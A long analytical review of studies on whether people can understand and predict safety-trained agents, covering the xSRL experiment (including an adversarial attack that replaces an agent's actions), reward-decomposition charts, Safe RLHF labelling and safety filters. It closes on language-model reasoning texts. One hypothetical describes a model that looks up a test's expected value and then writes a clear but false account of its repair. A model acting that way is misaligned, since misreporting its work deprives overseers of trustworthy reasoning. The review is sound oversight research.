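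Thananjeyan and colleagues say that their method keeps an agent away from danger if the risk critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Designers usually can't calculate risk exactly. The standard exact method becomes impractical beyond six continuous state variables, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, whose simulated car had more than 40 observations, so they used a learned critic instead. A filter that relied on the critic alone allowed some violations during training, but fewer than either method without a filter. Another filter simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy, and checked that it would stop safely. That filter had no violations in any of five training runs per task.

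The effect of a wrong estimate on people's predictions depends on what they can see. Suppose the critic estimates the risk of squeezing past at 0.10 when it is really 0.40, so the robot squeezes past. An observer who knows the rule and judges the gap correctly will expect the robot to go around. Another observer, who sees the critic's estimate on a screen, will predict the action correctly but believe the move is safe. In a study that measured only next-action prediction, the second observer would score higher, even though the first understands the danger better.

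Errors in this estimate would also affect the joint score, so separation doesn't cause the problem. But a clear threshold could make an unreliable number look more trustworthy than it is. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) warns that learned safety values can be wrong in familiar situations as well as new ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds that if a critic learns from an agent's own model of the world, errors in the model carry over to the critic.

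Both papers propose filters that adjust an agent's caution based on recent prediction errors. This may well make the agent safer, but it also makes the rule harder to understand. If the threshold moves between 0.1 and 0.2, going around the table, which has a risk of 0.15, will be acceptable at some times and not at others. An observer would have to know the current threshold to predict what the robot will do.

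## The experiment comparing separate and joint safety training

In *xSRL*, presented at the AI agents conference AAMAS in 2025, Risal Shahriar Shefin and three colleagues tested whether people find agents easier to understand when safety has its own policy. They questioned 270 people about agents with separate or joint safety training and concluded that separation helps. People did answer more questions correctly about the agents with separate safety policies, but the difference could be due to chance, and most of it came from one agent.

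Two of the researchers, Rahman and Alqahtani, had already argued for separate training in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), written with Liu. They wrote that when an agent learns the task and safety together, nobody can pinpoint which of the two is influencing its behavior. With two policies, one can at least tell which policy chose each action. They showed 41 online workers diagrams of an agent under attack, with and without a separate safety policy. About 85% of people correctly said whether the agent would end up in danger when it had the safety policy, compared with roughly 70% when it didn't. The study included no jointly trained agent, so it couldn't compare the two approaches.

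### Two critics and a graph

xSRL is also the name of the method that the researchers used to explain their agents. It starts with a task critic for reward and a risk critic for cost, both of which learn from the finished agent's behavior. Because the critics need only a record of the agent's states, actions and results, they can describe an agent of any design.

Training adjusts a critic to reduce the gap between its estimate for one step and a target based on what happened next. The paper prints this formula for the risk critic's error, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is an average over the actions the agent might take:

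½ (Q(s, a) − E[Q(s′, a′)])²

The formula leaves out the cost, so it can't be what the researchers intended. A critic that rated the risk of every action at zero would have no error, and neither would one that rated every action at 0.7. The standard form, which Thananjeyan and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues both use with minor variations, is:

½ (Q(s, a) − [c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]])²

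Here c is 1 if the agent breaks the safety rule on this step and 0 if it doesn't. The factor 1 − c removes any risk after a violation, because the attempt ends there.

In the example of the robot crossing a room, the robot had a one-in-five chance of bumping the table as it squeezed past on the second step. The target for that step is 1 if the robot bumps the table and 0 if it gets past, so the critic's estimate settles at 0.2. The target for the first step is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Without c, the second step would have nothing to pass back to the first.

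The omission of the cost is probably a misprint, since the definition of risk just before the formula includes it. But the published version of *xSRL* repeats the preprint's formula, and anyone who programmed the critic from it would get estimates with no information about danger.

The other part of the explanation is a graph of the agent's behavior. The basic method comes from *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022). A program collects up to 500 steps of the agent's behavior and groups similar states together. A person supplies simple statements, such as "the car is moving fast", and the program uses them to label each group. Each box in the graph is a group of states, and each arrow is an action, with the probability that it leads to another box. For the robot, an arrow might lead from "close to the table" to "at the door".

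A graph with more boxes is more accurate but harder to read. McCalmon and colleagues' program chooses the number of boxes by minimizing the sum of three numbers: the error in the graph's estimates of future reward, a measure of how much the agent's actions vary within each box, and a penalty for each box. In their user study, people with these graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for people with the next best kind of graph.

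Shefin and colleagues added critic values and decision labels to the graph. Each box shows the average values of the task critic and the risk critic for the states in it. If the agent has two policies, each arrow is labeled "task decision" or "safety decision", depending on which policy chose most of the agent's actions in that box.

### The attack

The experiment used a simulated environment called Navigation 2, where an agent moves across a flat space to a goal while avoiding obstacles, walls and the edges of the space. The agent observes only its own position. The researchers started with an agent trained by soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, without added safety measures.

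They used xSRL to find the agent's weak points. After recording 500 attempts and drawing the graph, they picked out the states where the risk critic put one of the agent's chosen actions above a threshold. They then ran another 500 attempts and replaced some of the agent's actions in those states with actions chosen by an adversary, a policy trained to cause as many safety violations as possible. With half of the actions replaced, the agent's safety score fell by about 72%. (The score is the share of the maximum length of an attempt during which the agent stays safe.)

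A developer can compare the graphs from before and after the attack to see where the agent needs protection. Shefin and colleagues protect the agent by adding a safety policy, which takes over whenever the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. The task policy does not need to be retrained.

### Three protected agents

Participants answered questions about agents with one of three kinds of protection.

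Rahman and colleagues' method, AdvExRL, first trains an adversary, then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible while preferring actions with a low expected cost. It measures this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is larger the less two probability distributions overlap. For example, if the adversary always heads for the nearest wall, the safety policy will tend to head away from that wall.

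RRL-MF is a model-free version of Recovery RL, the method with separate task and recovery policies described earlier. "Model-free" means that the recovery policy doesn't plan ahead using a model of the environment. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered an agent into nearby obstacles to give the critic examples of collisions before the agent started to learn the task.

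The experiment uses SQRL, which Srinivasan and colleagues introduced in *Learning to be Safe*, as its example of joint training. SQRL first trains a single policy in a setting where failures do little harm. It then trains that policy on the real task with a Lagrangian objective that combines reward with the safety critic's estimates.

However, SQRL also keeps safety partly separate, because it discards risky actions with the threshold filter described earlier. If every action it considers is too risky, it takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the threshold's effect in a task where the shortest route was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. Over several trials, the agent consistently took the long way around with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A person who knew the threshold might therefore have predicted this jointly trained agent's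 route quite well.

The experiment compared two agents that had a separate safety policy with one that had a separate safety critic and filter. A result in either direction would provide little evidence about agents that have no filter and whose training mixes reward and cost.

### What people had to do

The 270 participants were second-year students from various subjects and people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The researchers split them into nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of the three protected agents and one of three explanations: the two critics' values at the riskiest moments, the basic graph, or the full xSRL graph with the critics' values and the decision labels. Everyone received $1.50, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

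After an introduction to the environment, the attack and the critics, participants watched three videos. In the first, the agent reached its goal without an attack. In the second, it failed under attack, and in the third, it succeeded under attack because it had protection. Participants then answered three scored questions about the unprotected agent under attack, and the same three about the protected one:

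1. What action will the agent probably take in a high-risk state?
2. Why did it choose that action? (For example, it might be heading for the goal, avoiding danger or responding to the attack.)
3. Will it reach the goal safely?

They also chose which of the two agents, the unprotected or the protected one, was safer.

Shefin and colleagues report the following accuracy for the scored questions about protected agents:

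| Explanation | AdvExRL (separate) | RRL-MF (separate) | SQRL (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' values only | 74.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Basic graph | 80.0% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Full xSRL graph | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

With the full graph, people were most accurate about the two agents with separate safety policies. The researchers conclude that an agent's safety behavior is easier to understand when safety is trained separately rather than jointly. They suggest that RRL-MF came second because its risk estimates were less accurate than AdvExRL's.

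### A mistake in the results

The 40.2% for RRL-MF with the basic graph is almost certainly wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for the three protected agents with this graph is 73.7%, but the three figures in the table average 64.5%. Also, 30 people answering three questions give 90 answers, and 40.2% falls between 36 correct answers (40.0%) and 37 (41.1%). All the other figures in the table match a whole number of correct answers, allowing for rounding. If the 73.7% average is right, the correct figure is 67.8%, or 61 out of 90. The published version contains the same inconsistency.

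With this correction, we can calculate how many answers were right in each group. The counts and tests below are not from the paper, whose main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL | Lead of separate over joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' values only (of 90) | 67 | 62 | 57 | 8.3 points |
| Basic graph (of 90) | 72 | 61 | 66 | 0.6 points |
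| Full xSRL graph (of 90) | 73 | 71 | 65 | 7.8 points |
| Total (of 270) | 212 (78.5%) | 194 (71.9%) | 188 (69.6%) | 5.6 points |

The correction helps the researchers' case. If 40.2% were the true figure, the separate agents would lead overall by about 0.9 points instead of 5.6.

Even so, the totals don't split cleanly between separate and joint training. People gave 18 more correct answers about AdvExRL than about RRL-MF, but only 6 more about RRL-MF than about SQRL. If separate training were the main factor, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, which both use it, should have had similar scores, with SQRL clearly lower.

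### Testing the difference

A standard way to check whether a difference between two proportions could be due to chance is to divide it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the proportion correct in both groups combined. Researchers usually call a result significant if z is at least 1.96. For separate against joint training, this gives:

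z = (0.752 − 0.696) / √(0.733 × 0.267 × (1/540 + 1/270)) ≈ 1.7

The difference is not statistically significant, even though the formula overstates the strength of the evidence by treating all 810 answers as independent.

The comparison between AdvExRL and SQRL is more favorable to the researchers (z = 2.36). But each person gave three answers, and if the correlation among these is more than about 0.22, the design effect described earlier brings z below 1.96. A simple correction for testing three pairs of agents also raises the required z to 2.39, which this difference would narrowly miss even if the answers were independent.

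The paper emphasizes a comparison that uses only the groups with the full graph, which are smaller. In those groups, AdvExRL leads SQRL by 73 correct answers to 65, with a z of only 1.4.

These results leave open whether separation makes a difference. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the separate agents' lead runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points. An advantage of 10 points would be useful in practice, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

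The evidence that graphs help is stronger. For unprotected agents under attack, people got 163 of 270 answers right with each graph and 130 with the critics' values alone (z of about 2.9, or 2.3 if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.25). But the full graph was no better than the basic one for unprotected agents, and for protected agents it added only 10 correct answers out of 270 (z = 1.0). Shefin and colleagues take the results to confirm that their combined explanation is best, which seems too strong.

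People were also less accurate about unprotected agents than about protected ones (60% versus 77% with the full graph). This is a problem for oversight because overseers most need to understand the agents that are about to fail. Some of the gap probably comes from the attack itself, since actions that an adversary forces on an agent may be hard to predict from the agent's usual behavior.

### Choosing the safer agent

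The order of the three methods changed when people had to choose the safer of two agents. The choice was between an unprotected agent and the same kind of agent with protection, so guessing would be right half of the time. Converted from the paper's percentages, the numbers of correct choices were:

| Explanation | AdvExRL (separate) | RRL-MF (separate) | SQRL (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' values only (of 30) | 12 | 28 | 23 |
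| Basic graph (of 30) | 25 | 27 | 24 |
| Full xSRL graph (of 30) | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| Total (of 90) | 58 (64%) | 82 (91%) | 72 (80%) |

AdvExRL ranked first on the scored questions but last when people judged the agents' safety. It trailed SQRL on the safety judgment with a z of about 2.3, so the evidence that people judged AdvExRL's safety less accurately is about as strong as the evidence that they answered the scored questions about it more accurately. Each person made only one choice, so dependence between answers is not a problem here. People chose correctly 78% of the time for the two agents with separate safety training combined, and 80% for the agent with joint training.

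Shefin and colleagues note that people were more confident about RRL-MF than results on the scored questions would suggest, but they don't treat this question as a test of whether separation helps. It deserves at least as much weight as the scored questions, because choosing which version of an agent is safer is closer to an oversight decision than naming its next action, and an explanation of safety behavior should help people make that choice.

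The low score for AdvExRL comes mostly from people who saw only the critics' values. They chose the protected agent 12 times out of 30, slightly less often than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that people did better with graphs because a graph shows the agent's whole route, including whether it reaches its goal. The critics' values covered only the riskiest moments, when even a well-protected agent may appear to be in trouble.

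### Other possible causes

AdvExRL differed from the other agents in several ways, so even a large and consistent lead would not show that separate safety training was the cause.

AdvExRL was also the safest agent under this type of attack in Rahman and colleagues' earlier tests, which compared it with seven other methods. RRL-MF came second. People's accuracy on the scored questions in *xSRL* followed the same order. A safer agent may be easier to answer questions about regardless of how it learned to be safe, because "it will avoid the danger" and "it will reach the goal" are right more often.

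The attack may have favored AdvExRL too. Shefin and colleagues took their adversary from Rahman and colleagues, who had trained AdvExRL's safety policy to act as differently as possible from such an adversary. RRL-MF and SQRL had no comparable training. An attack that none of the three methods used in training would have been a fairer test.

The full explanation also gave people more information about the separate agents. An arrow labeled "safety decision" nearly explains why the agent chose an action. SQRL has only one policy, so these labels can't apply to it. This may be a benefit of separation, because a two-policy agent can accurately report which policy acted. But the benefit would come from the label, and people might do just as well with a jointly trained agent if the graph marked when its filter discarded an action.

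The results don't settle how much the labels mattered. The separate agents led by 0.6 points with the basic graph and 7.8 with the full one, as one would expect if the labels helped. But they led by 8.3 points when people saw only the critics' values, with no graph or labels. With so few people in each group, either pattern could be noise.

The graphs themselves were often wrong about what the agents did. To measure fidelity, the researchers ran each agent for about 2,000 steps and compared its behavior with five graphs:

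| Measure | Unprotected, no attack | Unprotected, under attack | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions matching the graph | 63.4% | 42.8% | 34.3% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Decision labels matching | Not applicable | Not applicable | 59.2% | 94.7% | Not applicable |
| Error in risk values | 44.5% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 62.8% |
| Error in task values | 30.4% | 39.2% | 32.6% | 27.4% | 25.6% |

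For all three protected agents, the graph matched the agent's action only about a third of the time. Yet people with the full graph answered 72% to 81% of the questions about these agents correctly. The main paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which answer was right. If they used the action shown in the graph, a person could have read the graph correctly and still been wrong about the agent. If they used the agent's real action, most people probably didn't get the right answer from the graph, unless it was unusually accurate in high-risk states.

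Participants could have answered some questions without any explanation. They had already watched a video of the protected agent reaching its goal under attack, so they had good reason to say it would succeed. No group saw only the videos, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added.

The risk estimates were least accurate for SQRL, which could have made its explanations less helpful. Shefin and colleagues think joint training caused this by making risk hard to isolate. That doesn't follow, because after training, a fixed policy has a definite probability of hitting an obstacle from each state, whether or not it learned safety separately. A critic trained afterwards could in principle estimate that probability equally well for either kind of agent. SQRL may instead have behaved more variably within each box of the graph. The researchers also write in the paper's introduction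 that the error in risk estimates was below 33.5% even under attack, but this was true only of AdvExRL's graph.

The researchers say that RRL-MF's risk estimates were low, so its task policy took most of the actions. This explains its high score for decision labels, since a graph that labeled nearly everything "task decision" would be right most of the time. It also means that RRL-MF's separate safety policy was seldom used, which makes the agent a weak example of how separation affects behavior.

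Finally, the paper describes only one trained agent for each method. In an earlier example, people's accuracy varied between agents trained by the same method with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With that much variation here, the comparison of two separate agents with one joint agent would have a standard error of almost 10 points (8 × √(1/2 + 1)), however many people took part, which is larger than the observed lead of 5.6 points. SQRL also had its own task policy, while the other two protected agents shared one, so some of the difference may not be due to safety training. The researchers also worked with agents in a second environment, a maze, but the comparison in the main paper uses only Navigation 2.

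### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would train many agents by each method. With the same standard deviation of 8 points between agents, it would need about 33 agents per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.6 points. This number accounts only for variation between agents. Detecting the same difference would also take about 1,000 independent answers per method, or roughly 500 people if each gives three answers with a correlation of 0.25. Training the agents should be feasible in such a simple environment, since Thananjeyan and colleagues trained ten per method in each of their simulated tasks.

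Their comparison could also guide the choice of joint agents. It included a plain Lagrangian method with no filter, as well as SQRL and other methods that combine reward and risk in one objective. All used the same basic learning algorithm, and those with a risk critic started from the same data. An experiment with people could use several of these methods so that the result wouldn't depend on the particular behavior of one.

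The researchers would then have to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the agent's safety. They could train extra agents and compare pairs with similar collision rates and task success under an attack not used to train either one. If people still understood the separately trained agent better, a difference in safety couldn't be the reason.

The explanations for both kinds of agent would need to be equally accurate and detailed. Some participants could see a graph with labels marking when safety changed an action, whether through a second policy or a filter. Others could see the same graph without the labels, and a baseline group could see only the videos. If separation helped only when people saw the labels, designers might get the same benefit by labeling the decisions of a jointly trained agent.

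The questions should cover new situations, with the agent's actual behavior as the correct answer. Some should be situations where the protection fails. Someone who had learned from a video only that protected agents succeed would get all of these wrong, and so would an overseer who relied on that lesson to decide whether to stop a robot.

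## Other experiments with separated objectives

*xSRL* compared agents that had learned safety in different ways. Other researchers have separated objectives when explaining an agent with a chart, labeling training data for a language model, designing a reward, or controlling a car. Most of their results favor separation, but only one of these experiments had people predict what an agent would do.

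### Charts that split an agent's expected reward

An ordinary critic gives one number for each action. This shows which action the agent prefers but not why. In *reward decomposition*, the agent has a separate critic for each source of reward and adds up their estimates to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the robot crossing the room loses 10 points for each bump. Going left, past the table, is worth 8.1 for reaching the door and −1.8 for the risk of a bump, or 6.3 in total. Going right is worth about 6.6 for reaching the door and 0 for bumps, so the robot goes right. A chart with a bar for each part shows that it does so to avoid the risk of bumping into the table.

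The robot still acts on the total, as a jointly trained agent does, so a large enough reward for reaching the door would make it squeeze past the table. Experiments with these charts therefore test the effect of showing an agent's objectives separately, not of training it for safety separately.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed such charts to people who had never studied AI. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Its six critics covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The 124 participants were in four groups. One group saw only the game, while the others also saw heat maps of what influenced the critics, reward charts, or both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target, then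 saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on whether they included four basic facts, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score. Only the group that saw both charts and heat maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both. But the people who saw charts, with or without heat maps, together did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), so charts alone may have helped too little to detect in groups of about 30. The scoring may also have favored people who saw charts. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximizes its score, 36 had seen charts, which show expected scores.

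Better descriptions did not clearly lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw neither did best. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, some of whom tried to take all of it into account. But if the four groups were equally good, this pattern would still appear by chance on three or more of the 14 decisions about 10% of the time. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalyzed this experiment with partial credit and found no significant difference.

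Some of the agent's decisions were hard for everyone to predict. At one point, it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally, and 77% of participants failed to predict this. Many expected it to attack the enemy tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened the agent's allies.

The charts also took effort to read. In a longer report on the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), people who saw charts rated their explanations as significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only heat maps did (p = 0.007). The group that saw both charts and heat maps ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

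The most useful result for safety may be that the charts exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for hitting its friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes acted at random and hit friends by accident. It no longer acted at random after training, so these predictions were unrealistic. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the charts. Most people who saw the charts still missed it, but it would have been very hard to find from a single total for each action.

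### Judging an agent's priorities

In later experiments with reward charts, participants answered questions about an agent's priorities instead of its next action. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had 127 people judge simulated cars on a highway and 159 people judge Pac-Man agents. Participants said which of two things an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, or that it was indifferent between them.

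The charts significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only with Pac-Man, and combining it with the charts made no significant difference overall. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close in importance. For example, one car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw charts, 55% ranked these correctly when the charts showed important moments and 44% when they showed random ones, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Without charts, 18% to 26% ranked them correctly.

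Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. A chart of how much reward an agent expects from each source almost directly shows which source matters most to it. In the Pac-Man experiment, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, the numbers in the charts. People who read the charts correctly would tend to match the answer key whether or not they understood how the agent would play.

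In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested the charts alongside COViz, a method that shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. COViz makes a car take its second-choice action, lets it drive normally for the next few steps, and shows the result next to what the car really did. Viewers might see the car stay behind another vehicle in one version and change lanes in the other.

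In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw three kinds, with a different car for each kind. Participants in both experiments had to say which of two rewards a car prioritized.

| What people saw | Correct in first experiment | Correct in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of behavior only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
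| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and charts | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments (p < 0.001). Practice could have helped in the second, where everyone saw the combination last, but the first did not have this problem. It is less clear whether people with only one explanation, who scored 40% to 48%, did better than guessing. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time if they had to choose one of the two rewards, but only 33% if they could also answer that the car was indifferent, as in the earlier experiments. Amitai and colleagues describe the scores as better than random, which fits the second possibility.

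In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 people ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though they answered most accurately with the combination. One said it was too confusing.

The highway experiments provide little evidence about safety. Every car lost 3 points for a crash, but the charts had bars only for changing lanes, speed and staying in the right-hand lane, so people couldn't see how a car weighed the risk of a crash. The questions also compared only those three rewards. Leaving out a bar can mislead viewers. Without the bar for bumps, the robot's chart would show 8.1 for going left and 6.6 for going right, so a viewer would expect the robot to go left.

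### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

People can also separate objectives when they judge the answers used to train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked raters to compare each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Raters who can give only one overall preference must decide which matters more, and different raters may decide differently.

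Raters agreed more often when they judged the two qualities separately. The last column of this table, a calculation that is not in the paper, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement they achieved, assuming that two raters choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Judgment | Agreement between raters | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% | 0.38 |
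| Safety alone | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

Researchers also checked a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of those they checked when raters had judged helpfulness and safety separately, but less than 80% when raters had given one overall preference.

Raters still often disagreed in their separate judgments. If agreement on helpfulness were unrelated to agreement on safety, two raters would agree on both for only about 46% of pairs (0.69 × 0.6653). This doesn't make separate labels worse than one overall preference, because they contain more information.

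Percentages of agreement can be misleading because they depend on how often raters would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It uses the same formula as the earlier base-rate correction, but replaces accuracy with observed agreement and the base rate with chance agreement.

In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use what they know about a person's preferences, one reviewer accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0, because a reviewer who accepts everything will always agree that often with one who accepts 199. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that both could recognize a bad pair.

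Agreement between raters can vary widely even when they are asked only about harm. In *SalamahBench* (2026), two people judged whether 500 Arabic prompts were harmful, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. In *DisaBench* (2026), people judged whether language models' responses were harmful to disabled people, and kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was lowest on responses that might express pity. The two studies used different material and different raters, so they provide little evidence about the effect of separating objectives.

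A single label can also create disagreements that separate labels would avoid. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) sorted answers into harmful, unhelpful or acceptable, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.50 on a sample of 400. In one case, one person called an answer harmful and another called it unhelpful, when it could have been both.

Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that people can predict a model's behavior, because raters judge answers they have already read. They may agree that instructions for making a poison are unsafe without knowing whether the trained model will provide them. Whether it will depends on what the model learns from their judgments and on the multiplier λ that combines the separate estimates of helpfulness and harm during training.

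In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later trained each of three language models both with separate labels for helpfulness and safety and with a single overall preference. They then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The models trained with separate labels won 87% to 88% of comparisons on helpfulness and 87% to 94% on safety. Those trained with one overall preference won 81% to 84% on helpfulness and 86% to 89% on safety. Separate labels did better for every model, although in one case the difference in safety was only 0.4 percentage points. The two kinds of label were also used with different training methods, which could explain some of the improvement. The study didn't test how well people could anticipate the models' answers.

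To test whether people can predict the models' behavior, researchers could show them new questions and ask whether each model would give a harmful answer. They would need to choose the questions deliberately, because after three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to only 2.45% of their test questions.

### Designing a reward in parts

Separation can also help people who design rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to adjust sliders until a robot followed a path on the screen. In one experiment, four sliders set how much weight to give a robot arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. People either found one combination of settings that worked in every environment or found separate settings for each, which a program then combined into a single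 reward.

The program treats each person's settings as evidence about the reward they really want. It assumes that people usually choose settings that produce a good path, though not always the best one:

probability of choosing the settings ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting path)

The program gives the designer's choices more weight when β is larger. If a room contains no vase, the vase slider has no effect on the robot's path there, so the slider's setting gives the program no information about how much vases matter. People can therefore ignore anything that isn't in the room they are working on.

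In two experiments, with 30 and 60 people, separate design took 51% less time on average, and people rated it easier. The resulting rewards also worked better in new environments, where the robot's shortfall from the best possible true reward was 70% smaller. In the first experiment, everyone did separate design first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The second experiment varied the order and had similar results.

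The advantage of separate design depended on how the problem was divided. With five kinds of terrain to consider, separate design was clearly better when each environment contained three or four of them. When each contained all five, people had to weigh all of them at once with either method, and when each contained only two, the trade-offs were easy with both. Separate design also saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

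Ratner and colleagues split the work by environment, not by safety and task. Participants still had to weigh the person's head against the vase in the same step, and the robot acted on one combined reward. Participants also didn't have to predict what the robot would do, because they could see its path after each change to the sliders. The study makes it plausible that designers would find it easier to set a safety limit and a task reward separately, but it didn't test this or whether anyone else could understand the resulting robot.

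### Anticipating a safety filter

In the racing-simulator experiment described earlier, a person did the task and a filter handled safety. The drivers knew their own goals, so they only had to anticipate the filter to predict the car's behavior.

Oh and colleagues assigned 29 drivers to the gradual filter, 29 to the conventional filter and 25 to no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five more minutes without help. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all the drivers that they might get help from an AI, so that expecting help would not by itself favor the groups with filters.

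Drivers rated the gradual filter better than the conventional one for control and comfort, even though it was active more often (30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%). It changed their inputs less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the researchers' scale), so frequent small corrections seem to have bothered people less than occasional large ones.

Ratings of control and smoothness were highest without a filter, but not significantly higher than with the gradual one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the gradual filter compromises neither. This conclusion is too strong, because a comparison between groups of 29 and 25 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.76 standard deviations. The filter could have noticeably reduced drivers' sense of control without the experiment detecting it.

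The researchers also asked drivers whether the AI's actions were predictable and whether those actions had surprised them. Drivers rated the conventional filter significantly less predictable than no filter, an odd comparison because the group without a filter had no AI actions to predict. Comparing the two filters would be more informative, but Oh and colleagues do not report a significant difference in predictability between them. On-screen cues showed drivers when and how a filter was intervening, but nobody asked them to predict what it would do.

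The simulator would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could pause it at random moments and ask drivers whether the filter was about to intervene. They would need to correct for how often each filter intervened. At the intervention rates in this experiment, always answering "no" would be right about 70% of the time for the gradual filter and 80% for the conventional one. Drivers who were right 80% of the time would therefore achieve about a third of the possible improvement over always answering "no" with the gradual filter, and none with the conventional filter.

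## Reading language models' reasoning and explanations

Drivers in the racing simulator had only the car's movements and a few on-screen cues to help them anticipate the filter, while people who oversee a language model often have pages of text. Many current models write what looks like a train of thought before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought* or *reasoning text*. A model can also explain its answer afterwards. Anyone can read this text, but that does not by itself make the model's behavior understandable.

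Suppose a model has to repair a program that fails a test. It writes that the program rounds a number too early, and then moves the rounding to the end. This text could have any of three properties:

- It is easy to read if a programmer can follow it without much effort.
- It is true to the computation if the early rounding really is what led the model to make the change. (This is fidelity.)
- It is useful for prediction if someone who has read it can better predict what the model will do with other programs. (This is simulatability.)

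The text about rounding would be clear but false if the model had looked up the number the test expects and searched for a change that produces it. A printout of all the model's internal numbers would accurately record the computation, but nobody could read it. Even a clear and accurate account of this repair might not help anyone predict how the model would repair a program with a different kind of fault.

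### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how the parts of a reasoning text depend on each other. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, worked through 15 grade-school math problems and solved all of them. The researchers split the reasoning into sentences, which they call steps. To find out whether a step depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier step, kept the rest of the text up to that point, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the step as causally dependent on the deleted one:

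s_c → s_t if M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1})

Here q is the math problem, s_c is the earlier step, s_t is the later step, and M is the next sentence the model writes. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

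Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a math problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences from earlier in the reasoning. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin with that sentence deleted.

In one example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 meters, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The right answer is the second, because without it the model wrote about what to find first instead of the target sentence. Most readers would probably choose the restatement.

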